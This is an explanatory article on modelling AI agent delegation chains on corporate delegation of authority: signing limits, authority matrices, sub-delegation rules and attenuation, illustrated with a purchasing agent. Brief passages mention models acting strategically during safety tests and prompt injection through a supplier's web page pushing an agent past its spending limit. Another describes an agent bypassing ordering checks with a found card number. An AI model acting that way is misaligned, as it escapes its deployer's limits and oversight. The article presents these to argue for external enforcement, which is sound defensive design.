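# Corporate delegation of authority as a template for chains of AI agents

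## What delegation of authority is, in a firm and among AI agents

Someone who delegates authority grants part of their right to act to another, who then acts on their behalf. In a company, the board of directors lets a chief executive run the business, the chief executive lets a department head sign contracts, and the department head lets a buyer order supplies. AI programs now do something similar when one splits up a task and hands the parts to other AI programs, along with the access they need. Several researchers and standards bodies propose governing these hand-overs as firms govern their staff, with written limits, rules on passing authority down, and procedures for taking it back.

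### Why a firm writes its delegations down

A company is a legal person. According to the Ninth Circuit's *4.2 Liability of Corporations*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, a corporation can act only through its employees, agents, directors and officers, and is therefore responsible for what they do within the scope of their authority. Because anyone with that authority can put the company in debt, the company has good reason to decide in advance who has it and how far each person's authority extends.

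Authority in a firm starts with the directors. In Britain, the *Model Articles for Private Companies Limited by Shares*, a default constitution for such companies, let the directors exercise all the company's powers. The directors may delegate any of these powers to any person or committee, to whatever extent and on whatever terms they think fit. They may also allow recipients to delegate the powers further, and they may revoke a delegation or change its terms. American boards work in much the same way. State law makes the board responsible for managing the business, and in a company of any size the board leaves operations to the chief executive and the managers below, according to the law firm Sidley Austin in NACD's *Delegated Authority* (2025), a guide for company directors. The board may rely on these people as long as its reliance is reasonable, and it must keep assessing whether it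 still is. Sidley Austin calls this continual assessment oversight.

Under Service Stream's *Delegations of Authority Policy* (2023), the Australian company's board reserves a list of powers for itself and delegates everything else that day-to-day management requires to the managing director, who sub-delegates to executives and other staff. The policy has two competing aims, which are to give people in some posts enough authority to spend money and sign contracts so that the business doesn't slow down, and to keep that authority low enough to control the risk of misuse.

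Firms differ on who holds powers that nobody has mentioned. At Service Stream, the managing director holds them if day-to-day management requires them. Under the *Delegated Authority Policy* (2020) of IHC, a New Zealand charity, the board keeps every power it has not expressly delegated, and staff without a written delegation may not spend money or sign contracts. Anyone who configures an AI agent faces the same choice between defaults.

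A delegation of authority policy is a firm's written rules on which posts may commit the firm, to what, and up to what amount. Many firms attach an authority matrix, a table showing which posts request, confirm or approve each type and amount of decision. The accounting firm EY and the Society for Corporate Governance, a professional body for company secretaries and in-house lawyers, surveyed more than 200 of the Society's members. Nearly 90% of the companies represented had a policy, according to EY's *Ernst & Young LLP and the Society for Corporate Governance release* (2025). Companies that employ members of a governance society probably take these matters more seriously than most, so the share among all firms may well be lower. Even in this group, only 40% of respondents reported regular training on changes to the policy, according to EY's summary of the survey, *How delegation of authority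 (DOA) can enhance operational efficiency*.

### Principal, agent and counterparty

These policies are based on agency law, which governs cases where one person (the agent) acts for another (the principal) in dealings with an outsider (the counterparty). It determines when the agent's acts bind the principal, what the agent and principal owe each other, and who is liable to the counterparty when something goes wrong. The standard American summary is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006). Under its definition, the principal must agree to have the agent act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent must agree to act on those terms.

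The central notion is actual authority. An agent has it if, at the time of acting, the agent reasonably believes, in line with what the principal has communicated, that the principal wishes the agent to act in that way. Suppose a manager tells a buyer to spend up to $5,000 on any one purchase. An order for $4,000 is within the buyer's actual authority. If the manager then writes "no more orders this month" and the buyer reads the message, the authority is gone, even if the company's matrix still shows $5,000 against the buyer's post. The test turns on communication and on a reasonable reading of it. An agent also has a duty to act only within actual authority and to follow the principal's lawful instructions. (An act outside actual authority may still bind the principal if the counterparty reasonably relied on the principal's own words or conduct, which lawyers call apparent authority.)

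### AI agents, orchestrators and sub-agents

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose actions and takes them through tools, such as a database query, a mail program or an ordering form. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model receives a list of tools with their descriptions and outputs a structured request to use one. The surrounding program then carries out the request and returns the result, which may affect the model's next step.

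The same review arranges the parties in five layers. A human user sets the task. The deployer, the firm that puts the agent to work, chooses the model and tools, sets policy and supplies the credentials. The orchestrator, an AI agent, divides the task and hands parts of it to others. Sub-agents receive their task and permissions from another AI agent. Tools, the bottom layer, carry out the final operations.

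A manufacturer, for example, might deploy a purchasing agent. The operations manager gives it authority to spend up to $5,000 per purchase and $20,000 per month. The agent is an orchestrator that works through four sub-agents, which buy packaging, spare parts, office supplies and cleaning materials. On Monday the manager asks for 2,000 cartons by Friday. The orchestrator passes the job to the packaging sub-agent, along with access to supplier catalogues and the firm's ordering system. The sub-agent compares three suppliers and submits an order for $3,800. The ordering system checks the request, places the order and returns a confirmation, which reaches the manager through the orchestrator. The firm will receive a bill for $3,800, although no employee chose the supplier or approved the price.

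A delegation chain is the sequence of grants from the original principal to the one who acts. Here it runs from the firm to the manager, then to the purchasing agent, and then to the packaging sub-agent. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a proposal for securing such systems, represents the chain as an ordered list that begins with a human, with each later member receiving its authority from the one before. Surapani and colleagues point out that chains in practice also branch and merge. A sub-agent with several grantors is part of a delegation graph.

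In agency law, a subagent is a person whom an agent appoints to do what the agent undertook to do, and the appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. Engineers use the same words for programs, but the law does not treat programs as persons, so neither the purchasing agent nor the packaging sub-agent is an agent in the legal sense.

### Ability, permission and authority

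The carton order required three separate things of the packaging sub-agent: technical ability, permission and authority. The sub-agent had the technical ability because it could compose an order and reach the ordering system. It had permission, meaning that the system would accept the order. It also had authority, a right to act for the firm that was passed down the chain from the manager.

An agent may have authority, permission or ability without having all three. Suppose someone mistakenly set the ordering system's cap at $10,000. The system would then accept a $7,000 order from the sub-agent, even though nobody gave the purchasing agent the right to spend that much at once. The sub-agent could also write an order for $12,000, but the system would refuse it. If the sub-agent's access has lapsed, it has authority to buy $3,800 worth of cartons but no permission to do so. A sub-agent that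 found a company card number in an old email might be able to buy directly from a supplier's website, bypassing the firm's ordering system and its checks.

*Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early, undated draft by Bucci and Lu, is built around this distinction. It was produced for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry body that works on digital identity standards. The report defines authority as the legitimate right to act, as distinct from what a system is able to do. Among people, rules, professional norms and personal accountability keep the two separate. Bucci and Lu argue that in software only explicit design does this, through access controls and checks at the point of action. Without these controls, a system acts up to the limit of what it can do.

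Even good controls rely on a simplified record of what the principal authorized. The manager may have meant "the usual supplies for this plant, from suppliers we know", but the credential, a digital token that a program presents to show its rights, may record only "orders up to $5,000". Bucci and Lu treat this gap between the principal's understanding and its technical form as a lasting problem, since a system can stay within its token and still depart from what the principal intended. Surapani and colleagues make the related point that an agent may hold a valid token yet lack delegated authority for a particular request. Knowing which agent sent the request does not establish that authority either. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore separates identity binding, which establishes who acts for whom, from delegation, which limits the authority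 each agent receives.

### The case for treating AI agents like delegates in a firm

An AI agent saves little work if a person has to approve every action, but without limits it can commit its deployer to anything it is technically able to do. Firms have long had the same problem with employees. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) argues that institutions already delegate by approving rules rather than every action, and that AI agents need an equivalent. It proposes a "delegation envelope", the set of actions that satisfy the deployer's conditions. The agent may act on its own inside the envelope, must ask at the boundary, and must escalate or abstain outside it.

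The broadest proposal is Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026). It argues that delegation transfers authority, responsibility and accountability as well as splitting up a task, and that it requires clear roles, boundaries and intent, and a way to establish trust between the parties. The paper draws on research on human organisations.

Tomašev and colleagues first borrow the principal-agent problem, in which a delegate may have its own aims and withhold information from the principal. They think most current AI agents have no hidden agenda, although they cite experiments in which models behaved strategically during safety tests. They consider badly specified objectives a likelier source of trouble. For instance, a purchasing agent told only to cut the price per carton might buy ten years' supply to get a bulk discount.

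Tomašev and colleagues also borrow the zone of indifference, the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without critical thought. For an AI agent, training and system instructions set this range, and the agent carries out any request that breaks no safety rule. In a long chain, a small misunderstanding at the top can then pass through every link unchallenged. They want agents to recognise when a request is ambiguous, even if it is technically safe, and either challenge whoever sent it or ask for human verification. They take the idea that oversight should vary with the task from contingency theory, the view that no single structure suits every organisation. They also draw on span of control (how many subordinates one manager can supervise) and the authority gradient (a gap in standing that keeps juniors from speaking up).

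Their framework has five requirements:

- Dynamic assessment: the delegator keeps checking a recipient's competence, resources and current load.
- Adaptive execution: it can switch recipients in the middle of a task if performance drops or circumstances change.
- Structural transparency: records make it possible to attribute both successes and failures.
- Scalable market coordination: agents find one another and agree terms through markets, with reputations to guide the choice.
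- Systemic resilience: strict roles, enforced bounds and security measures keep a single failure from spreading.

For the cartons, the orchestrator would first divide the job until each part had a result that someone or something could verify. Tomašev and colleagues call this rule contract-first decomposition. The orchestrator would then choose a recipient for each part, decide how it would report, grant it only the access its part requires, and verify the result before closing the task. Short, routine, low-stakes jobs could skip the procedure, because its overhead might exceed their value.

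Only part of this design is corporate. It borrows most clearly from the firm in how it handles roles, boundaries and permissions. Its agents also bid for work, post bonds and lose permissions when their reputation falls, which are market mechanisms with no counterpart in a firm's authority policy. The design is argued from earlier literature and has no trial of a working system to support it.

Bucci and Lu reach a similar model starting from identity and access control. A person's authority may come from a role, a contract or another legal instrument, and an organisation's from statute or agreement. Software has only the authority that such a person or organisation grants it. In their account, a system that only recommends a purchase exercises no authority, but one that places the order acts as a delegate, and the conditions on its grant apply as they would to a human delegate in an equivalent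 role. Every grant adds a link to the chain, and if nobody can reconstruct the chain afterwards, the basis for the action becomes unclear. They consider the check immediately before an action the most important, and the system should refuse to act by default if that check cannot be completed. They also caution that governance models made for human agents "do not transfer directly" to systems that run at machine speed across organisational boundaries.

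Other sources borrow more literally from corporate delegation. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that looks up an AI agent's authority in the same organisational record that governs human delegates. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) treats delegation as a contractual relation between a person and an agent, and the agent may pass portions of its authority to another agent. An employee might, for example, let an email agent read her mailbox only while it operates inside the corporate network. Holmström (2026) describes "delegation contracts" that a firm renegotiates as models and tools change. In *Governing AI agents from the boardroom*, the Australian law firm MinterEllison makes a simpler argument to company directors, saying that no board would let a human workforce operate without reporting lines and defined limits of authority, and that AI agents could soon make up a significant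 part of the workforce.

### Two assumptions behind the analogy

All these proposals assume, as firms mostly do, that the delegate understands its limits and respects them. Agency law makes the agent's reasonable understanding part of the definition of actual authority. Firms also rely on this understanding, which is why they train staff and Service Stream has an acknowledgement form for its delegations. A buyer who finds the rules unclear can ask, or decline to sign. Bucci and Lu argue that automated systems do not replicate this judgement, so an ambiguity that a person would have resolved may lead to an unintended action. They propose spelling out the limits in advance. Tomašev and colleagues rely more on the agent, which they want to notice and raise ambiguities.

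The analogy also assumes that someone can enforce the limits on the delegate. Firms do this partly beforehand, as when a bank refuses a payment that lacks a second signature, and partly afterwards, through discipline and dismissal. An AI agent has no job or salary to lose. Bonds and reputations might replace some of that pressure, but most of the proposals rely mainly on checks before the action. For the purchasing agent, every order from every sub-agent has to pass through a system that can refuse it and that has the right figures, including the running total for the month. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, found few documented deployments that reliably trace an agent's consequential actions to a person, keep them within what that person delegated, and leave them open to challenge afterwards. The main gaps they identified were enforcement at the moment of action and limits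 on the combined effect of many separate actions.

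## Signing limits

A signing limit is the largest commitment that a person in a given position, or an AI agent, may make without someone else's approval. The purchasing agent's limit, for example, is $5,000 per purchase. Firms record these limits in an authority matrix, along with rules on what counts toward each limit and which decisions the limits don't cover.

### Reading an authority matrix

The Association of Corporate Counsel (ACC), a professional body for in-house lawyers, publishes a sample matrix for a holding company with subsidiaries. ACC's *Delegation of Authority* has a row for each type and size of decision and a column for each post. A letter in each cell gives that post's role: R for request, C for confirm, A for approve and I for inform. These are the rows for general goods and services:

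| Amount | Department head | Subsidiary's head of finance | Subsidiary's chief executive | Holding company's head of finance | Head of holding company | Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $5,000 | Approve | Inform | | | | |
| $5,001–$49,999 | Request | Inform | Approve | | | |
| $50,000–$100,000 | Request | Confirm | Confirm | Confirm | Approve | |
| Over $100,000 | Request | Confirm | Confirm | Confirm | Approve | Inform |

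Suppose the operations manager who set up the purchasing agent counts as a department head. The manager can approve the $3,800 carton order alone and only has to inform the subsidiary's head of finance. A $7,000 order needs approval from the subsidiary's chief executive. For a $60,000 order, three people confirm the request before the head of the holding company approves it. The board doesn't approve any of these purchases, however large, but it is told about those above $100,000.

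The approver also depends on the type of purchase. The head of the holding company approves $120,000 of general goods, the subsidiary's chief executive approves the same amount of material for inventory, and the board approves the same amount of capital expenditure. Whoever classifies a purchase therefore strongly influences who approves it. An AI agent that fills in its own order forms classifies its own purchases, so someone has to check the category as well as the price.

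### What the amount measures

A $5,000 limit is unclear until the firm decides what counts toward it, and ACC's sample doesn't define this for general purchases. Suppose the packaging sub-agent finds a supplier that will deliver cartons for $1,800 a month, on a one-year contract that renews automatically for a second year and gives the buyer an option on a third. Each payment is within the agent's limit. But the contract is worth $43,200 over two years, which would need approval from the subsidiary's chief executive, and $64,800 over three, which would need approval from the holding company.

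Institutions that define the amount tend to count the whole contract. Dartmouth's *Signature Authority Policy* adds up all the years of a contract to determine whether it needs legal review or notice to the chair of the board. San Jacinto College's *Contract Authority* counts automatic renewals but not optional ones, which gives $43,200 for the cartons. An older US Postal Service purchasing rule, *2-41.6 Actions Exceeding a Contracting Officer's Delegated Authority*, has the officer estimate the probable total, including options and renewals, which could give the full $64,800. San Jacinto's rule is easier to automate because a program can calculate the result from the contract's dates and price. The Postal Service's rule requires a judgement about whether the buyer will use the option.

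Amendments raise the same problem. At Royal Roads University (2023), in Canada, a signer may approve an amendment only if the total contract value, including the amendment, is within the signer's limit. Under that rule, the purchasing agent couldn't add $1,500 of cartons to a $4,200 order, because the new total would be $5,700. When an agreement sets terms for later orders without fixing a quantity, Dartmouth asks staff to estimate the likely spending, and each later order must also follow the signature rules.

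Even a single card payment can have two amounts. *Issuing for agents*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, explains that a seller first requests authorization for an expected amount and later settles the final one. In one example, the buyer authorizes $75 and the seller takes $92. An order that the purchasing agent places at $4,950 could therefore cost more than $5,000, even though the check worked correctly at the time.

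### Limits that do not depend on the amount

Some commitments are risky at any price. An $800 order could eventually cost the firm far more if it contains an indemnity, a promise to cover the other side's losses. Family Business Magazine's *Approval Authorities Matrix* therefore requires legal review of any contract with an indemnity clause that adds to the company's liability, regardless of the contract's value or length. Signing limits can also depend on duration. In Loyalist College's *Contract Review and Signing Authority*, a senior vice-president can approve a lease of up to ten years and $1.5 million. A lease that exceeds either figure also needs the president and the board of governors.

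Many rows in ACC's sample have no amount. The general counsel approves intellectual property licences. The subsidiary's chief executive approves the hiring of ordinary staff, and the board approves the hiring of executives. The board also reserves some matters for itself whatever their value, including mergers, purchases and sales of real estate, and decisions to sue.

Changes to the matrix also need the board's approval. Otherwise, an executive could get around any limit by raising it. The rule carries over easily to AI agents. Mercury, a financial technology company, sells virtual payment cards for them, and its *Agent cards* explains that only a person using the company's app can set or change a card's limit. The agent can't do it through the software connection it uses to pay.

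### Why limits attach to posts

Firms usually set a signing limit for each position, and whoever holds the position can sign up to that limit. Red Deer Polytechnic's *Delegation of Signing Authority Procedure* (2023) defines signing authority as a legal power that the board delegates to positions. Virginia Tech's *Signature Policy* lets the vice president for finance sign purchase contracts of up to $6 million, the director of procurement up to $1 million, and senior area administrators up to $10,000.

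This saves the firm from rewriting its policy whenever someone leaves, and it lets a colleague check a signature against a job title. It also ties the limit to the work, so a director of procurement gets a high limit because the job involves large contracts, whoever holds it. The drawback is that a newcomer gets the same limit as a veteran. Anoka Technical College in Minnesota instead sets each person's authority individually and considers length of service along with position (*Procedure 1A.2.4 Delegation of Authority*).

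### The purchasing agent's limits as a machine rule

A computer can enforce a limit only if someone has written down everything it needs to check. Rijo (2026), in *Approval threshold*, divides a limit into a measure, an amount and an escalation path, which names who decides when a request goes over the amount. The purchasing agent needs a few more fields:

| Field | Value | Check before each order |
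|---|---|---|
| Action type | Create a purchase order | Refuse every other action |
| Resource | The firm's ordering system and its approved suppliers of packaging, spare parts, office supplies and cleaning materials | Match the supplier and goods against the list |
| Data class | Product details, quantities and delivery addresses | Refuse orders that contain customer or staff records |
| Amount per act | $5,000, including tax, delivery and automatic renewals | Calculate the value of the whole contract |
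| Amount per month | $20,000 per calendar month for all four sub-agents together | Add the order to the month's total |
| Expiry | December 31 | Compare with today's date |
| Escalation | Any order over either amount, from a new supplier or on changed terms | Hold the order for the operations manager |

The $3,800 carton order passes if the supplier is on the list and the month's earlier orders total no more than $16,200. An order for $5,200 waits for the manager's decision. A request to cancel a supplier's contract fails immediately, because the agent may only create orders.

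The resource field applies even when the agent finds a lower price. *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026), from the payments news site PYMNTS, describes a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier. If the agent then finds a cheaper quote elsewhere, the approval doesn't cover that purchase, even if it is within the card's limit.

The expiry date makes the firm reconsider the figures periodically. Prices rise, so a limit that suited the firm ten years ago may now require higher approval for routine orders. Rijo notes that US law set the limit on federal purchases without competing quotes at $2,500 in 1994, and that a 2025 rule raised it to $15,000.

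Payment cards can already enforce part of the table. One example from Stripe limits a card to $100 per authorization and $1,000 per month, and another restricts a travel agent's card to airlines and hotels. The software takes amounts in cents, so the purchasing agent's limits would be entered as 500000 and 2000000. Typing 5000 for the first would set a limit of $50. The firm can also have its own program approve or decline each charge, for instance by checking the seller against the one named for that order. By default, if the program doesn't respond within two seconds, the card's standing rules determine whether the charge goes through.

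Signing limits need more exact wording for a program than for people. In ACC's matrix, one row covers borrowing of less than $300,000 and the next covers borrowing of more than $300,000, so a loan of exactly $300,000 belongs to neither. A finance director would ask what to do, but a program needs a rule for that case, and the safe choice is to refuse. "Per month" also needs a definition. If it means a calendar month, the agent could spend $20,000 on January 31 and another $20,000 the next day. A limit on the rolling 30-day total would prevent this.

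### Limits in a prompt and limits outside the model

*Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on AI systems that probe computer networks for weaknesses, explains why a check outside the model protects better than a rule in the prompt, the text instructions that the model receives. The prompt is the easiest place to put an AI agent's limit. The manager could write "never place an order above $5,000", much as a firm hands its policy to a new buyer. This makes the model less likely to propose a forbidden action, but it doesn't stop the action once the model has proposed it. An outside check examines each proposal and carries out only those that satisfy the rule.

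Let *p* be the probability that the model proposes an order above $5,000. If the limit exists only in the prompt, nothing blocks the order, so the probability of a violation is at least *p*. An attacker can raise *p* through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in something the model reads, such as a supplier's web page. This makes *p* at least the attack's success rate. With a check outside the model, the probability of a violation is zero whatever *p* is, even if the attacker controls the model completely, because the model can only propose orders. Operating systems have long controlled programs this way, with a component called a reference monitor.

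That zero doesn't cover purchases that bypass the ordering system, such as one made with a stray company card number. It also depends on the check getting the amount right. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of AI agents overrunning their budgets, tested software that sets money aside before each call to a model. A version with a fixed formula set aside too little when the prompts included tools. Another version estimated the cost from the full message and refused the over-budget call before it cost anything.

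Relying on the model to keep count looks like a poor alternative. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) tested whether models would limit their use of tools that carried a cost. When the prompts only implied the cost, every model failed to regulate its tool use. The budgets covered tool calls, not company purchases, but a monthly spending cap requires similar bookkeeping.

Other designs apply the rule at different points. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents a framework for rules about the order of actions, which for the purchasing agent might include "check the stock before ordering". It applies the rules while the model composes its request, so that the finished request complies. The *Agent Governance Protocol* from BIAN, a banking standards body, checks the finished request before it is executed. Before an agent can approve a $125,000 payment to a vendor, it must declare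 the action, prove its authority and pass a policy check. A person must also approve if the stakes are high enough, and the protocol blocks the payment if any step is missing.

### The World Economic Forum's authorization profile

A firm also needs a record of why it gave an agent these limits and who is responsible for them. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, proposes keeping this record in an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. Each profile authorizes one system to act in one workflow, so a firm that uses the same agent for purchasing and for customer service would write two. The purchasing agent and its four sub-agents would share a profile, because the Forum treats agents that work together as one system.

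The profile has seven sections:

- A, identity and scope: the agent's purpose, its boundaries and a named owner.
- B, operating context: the workflow, users, systems, classes of data and jurisdictions.
- C, authority and consequential events: what the agent may do, may do on conditions, and may not do.
- D, controls and enforcement: the technical means that hold the agent to section C.
- E, evaluation evidence and promotion gates: the tests it must pass before release and before any increase in authority.
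- F, monitoring, incidents and change log: what it does in operation and what the firm has changed.
- G, sign-offs and re-authorization: who approved it and when they must review it.

Section C most closely resembles an authority matrix. For the purchasing agent, an order within both limits from an approved supplier would be permitted, a larger order would be conditional, and a change to its own limits would be prohibited. The section also contains a register of consequential events, meaning acts with serious legal, financial, safety or similar effects. For each one, the firm records why it matters, whether it is reversible, what check applies, who approves it and where an unresolved case goes. The World Economic Forum also suggests capping the agent's running costs, which the $20,000 for purchases doesn't include.

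Unlike a matrix on paper, section D requires a technical control to enforce every boundary in section C. No critical boundary may depend solely on oversight by another AI. The Forum recognises that developers also shape an agent's behaviour through training and prompts, but it wants governance to focus on system-level controls. *Agentic Security* argues for the same focus.

The profile departs from corporate practice when the holder of the authority changes. A new director of procurement receives the post's full limit on the first day. An AI deployment resembles a post, and its model resembles the person who holds it, but the World Economic Forum ties the test results to a particular configuration. A firm that replaces the model therefore has to decide whether the agent needs new tests and a new approval. This is closer to Anoka Technical College's individual delegations, and it seems right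 because a new model may behave differently under the same instructions.

The Forum developed the profile from workshops and interviews, calls it an early contribution, and reports no trial of it. For now, the profile is mainly a document for people to read, but the Forum hopes software will be able to enforce later versions directly.

### Open terms and acts without a price

Some corporate rules have no obvious machine version. Under Family Business Magazine's matrix, a contract outside the "ordinary course of business" needs legal review if it exceeds $5,000 or 12 months. A factory manager knows that buying cartons is ordinary and that an exclusive five-year deal with a carton maker probably isn't. Royal Roads University similarly requires staff to tell a vice-president about any commitment with an unusual level of financial or reputational risk.

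The firm could replace "ordinary" with a list of goods it has bought in the past year and suppliers it already uses. A program can apply the list reliably, but it will make mistakes that a person wouldn't. It would hold up an order with a sensible replacement supplier during a strike and allow new office chairs the week after the firm decided to close the office. An AI model might catch the chair order, but it could also misjudge what is ordinary, which is the kind of error the outside check was meant to remove.

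A reasonable compromise is to have the list set what the agent may do alone and let a model send additional cases to a person, so that the model could make the limit stricter but never looser. Firms can also reduce how many cases need judgement. Dartmouth requires staff to use its standard contract forms for certain transactions and forbids changes without written approval from its lawyers and another office. If the purchasing agent could order only on the firm's standard terms, nobody would have to search each contract for an indemnity.

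Dollar limits also don't restrict acts that have no price. Deleting a database costs nothing, so both a $5,000 limit and a $20,000 cap allow it. ACC's sample has rows for lawsuits and patents but none for deleting data. A firm can leave deletion out of its matrix because few employees have the necessary access and those few understand the consequences, but an AI agent may have the access without understanding them.

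The action type field is enough to limit the purchasing agent, which may only create orders. An agent that maintains the supplier catalogue is harder to limit because it has to delete some entries. The World Economic Forum recommends stricter limits on irreversible acts, but some deletions can be reversed, for example by restoring the catalogue from last night's backup if the backup worked. The check would therefore have to confirm that a recent backup exists. It could also limit the number of deletions, such as to 20 a day, in place of a price limit.

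### What firms allow in 2026

Firms have begun to give AI agents money to spend. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* quotes Mercury's chief executive, Immad Akhund, as saying that customers were already manually issuing its ordinary virtual cards to agents. With the new agent cards, the company sets the budget, the eligible merchants and the spending categories, and the system declines everything else. Mercury describes daily, weekly or monthly limits, which would enforce the purchasing agent's $20,000 limit but leave its $5,000 limit per purchase to another system. *Spend Controls for AI Agents*, from Mercury's competitor Meow, describes a default of zero dollars, the same default that IHC, the New Zealand charity, has for its staff. Meow's account holders have to switch on each type of payment, and card issuance has daily and per-transaction caps.

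Advertising offers more detailed figures, because AI agents already buy advertising space. Rijo describes an example from the documentation of the Ad Context Protocol, an open standard for these purchases. The agent works within a $50,000 campaign plan, may move up to $5,000 between sellers, and may spend up to $20,000 per transaction. When it proposes a $25,000 television purchase, the system refers the decision to a person. These amounts show what firms can configure, and actual limits may be quite different. Open-source software from IAB Tech Lab, an industry standards group, caps each proposed transfer at 30% of the budget and, by default, holds every booking for approval. Fluency, which says it manages $3 billion a year in advertising, doesn't let language models execute anything.

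In some industries, most firms still give their AI agents a signing limit of zero. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports that every wholesale firm, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms in its survey let agents look up information but not act on it.

Firms also seem to have become more cautious about acts that have no price. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two surveys by the news site VentureBeat of organisations that use autonomous agents. The surveys asked about changes to live software that go ahead after automated tests, without human review. The share of respondents that already allowed some of these changes, or were preparing to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. So large a fall in one month may partly reflect who answered.

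## Sub-delegation

The operations manager in the running example lets the purchasing agent spend up to $5,000 per purchase. Whether the agent may give part of that authority to the packaging sub-agent is a separate question. Sub-delegation means passing on delegated authority, and organisations' rules about it for their staff vary widely. Designers of AI agents mostly agree that no grant may be wider than the grant it comes from, but two widely used products only partly follow this rule.

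### When staff may pass authority on

At UNOPS, the United Nations office for project services, staff may sub-delegate authority by default. Under UNOPS's *Delegation of Authority* (2026), in force since October 1, the executive director delegates to direct reports, who may delegate to their own direct reports, and so on down the hierarchy. The annex that lists the powers of senior posts can restrict this, as can the person who granted the authority. A later clause allows further delegation "as approved by the Delegator", so a cautious employee would probably ask the delegator first.

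Adelaide University's *Delegation Policy*, in force since January 2026, sets the opposite default. Someone who holds a power from the university's council may sub-delegate it only if the council has expressly authorised this. The sub-delegation must have the same or narrower limits and appear in the university's register, and the recipient may not pass it on. Flinders University's *delegations guidance notes* set the same default. Under the University of Sydney's *delegations of authority rule*, only the vice-chancellor may sub-delegate authority.

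Some organisations forbid sub-delegation in the document that grants authority. Fairleigh Dickinson University's template *Delegation of Authority Letter* has blanks for the largest contract the delegate may sign, the subject of the contracts and the start date, but clause 4 forbids sub-delegation in every case. A colleague who also needs to sign contracts must get a separate letter from an official with the power to issue one.

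The University of Saskatchewan normally allows only one step of sub-delegation. The recipient must be a position whose holders have suitable experience and training. The grant must be in writing, state the types of contract and the maximum amount, and be copied to the legal and finance offices. Only deans and other heads of units may allow a further step, and only for contracts under $500,000 that the vice-president for administration has approved. The university gives up little control through this exception, because the vice-president has already approved the contract.

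Delegation during an absence works differently. Under Toronto Metropolitan University's *Delegation of Financial Signing Authority Policy* (2013), an employee who goes on vacation or leave can give a stand-in all of their authority and limits. The employee's manager doesn't have to approve this, but it should last no more than three months. The manager must approve a permanent delegation, even one that covers only part of the employee's authority. At UNOPS, an officer-in-charge similarly gets all of an absent manager's authority except what the annex or the manager excludes. The stand-in takes the manager's place, so the chain of authority below the manager doesn't get longer.

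An oversight has different consequences under each default. If a UNOPS manager forgets to restrict a sensitive power, that power can pass down the hierarchy unnoticed. If Adelaide's council forgets to authorise a sub-delegation, work stops until someone asks for it. AI agents can set up a chain and act on it within seconds, so a delay is usually less harmful than an unnoticed delegation.

### Why a delegate may not delegate

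Adelaide's default reflects an old legal maxim, *delegatus non potest delegare*, or "a delegate may not delegate". The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Delegations* (2025), written for Australian officials who prepare legislation, explains that under this maxim a delegate can't pass on a power created by statute unless the legislation expressly allows it. The permission has to come from the source of the power, so the delegation itself can't grant it.

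The rule exists because the choice of delegate matters. Parliament, or a private principal, gives a power to someone whose office or judgement it trusts. If that person could pass the power to anyone else, the principal would no longer control who decides. The guidance note's examples of powers that may be unsuitable for delegation include important powers that the holder should exercise personally and powers that involve high policy. Parliamentary committees also prefer the range of possible delegates to be as small as practicable.

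The main exception is consent. In private business, a principal can authorise an agent, expressly or by implication, to appoint others, and Britain's model articles let directors give this permission when they delegate. The maxim also allows a delegate to get help with a decision. The University of Adelaide's *Principles* (2017) allowed a delegate to appoint an advisory committee, as long as the delegate made the decision.

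The purchasing agent could use its sub-agents in the same way. The packaging sub-agent could compare carton suppliers and recommend one, and the purchasing agent could then place the order itself, without delegating any authority to buy. But if the purchasing agent ordered whatever the sub-agent recommended, the sub-agent would in practice be choosing the supplier.

According to Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, a public body's power to delegate doesn't authorise automated decisions, because the delegate must be human. An agency that wants computers or AI to exercise a statutory power needs separate provisions in the legislation. A government department therefore can't simply add AI agents to its list of delegates, though this limit doesn't affect a manufacturer buying cartons.

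### What a delegator may give, and to whom

Nobody can grant more authority than they hold. UNOPS may discipline staff who claim to delegate authority they don't have. At the University of Saskatchewan, delegates may pass on only the authority that the university's policy gives their own position. At Toronto Metropolitan University, they may pass on only authority that falls within their own accounts and dollar limits. A department head with a $5,000 limit therefore can't give a buyer a $10,000 limit. In software, a purchasing agent with a $5,000 limit might well be able to issue credentials for $10,000, unless something compared them with the agent's own.

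Delegators must also choose suitable people. At UNOPS, they may delegate only to qualified and capable staff, and they must consider the nature, complexity and risk of the task. The delegation takes effect only after the recipient has completed the relevant training.

An AI agent may be poorly placed to make this choice because, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, it can be competent at its own task without knowing enough to judge whether other agents are capable or trustworthy. They suggest "meta-permissions", which limit what an agent may grant to others, and an external verifier that checks a proposed grant when the agent can't. The manufacturer could, for example, let the purchasing agent pass ordering authority only to its four existing sub-agents. The manufacturer would test each sub-agent before approving it, which is closer to UNOPS's training requirement than leaving the choice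 to the purchasing agent.

### Attenuation

Attenuation is the rule that each grant in a chain is no wider than the one it comes from. Engineers often call the agent that makes a grant the parent and the agent that receives it the child. For the purchasing agent, a full set of conditions would be:

- operations(child) ⊆ operations(parent)
- resources(child) ⊆ resources(parent)
- amount per purchase(child) ≤ amount per purchase(parent)
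- budget(child) ≤ remaining budget(parent)
- expiry(child) ≤ expiry(parent)
- depth(child) < depth(parent)

The symbol ⊆ means everything on the child's list is also on the parent's. Depth is how many more times the recipient and its successors may pass the authority on.

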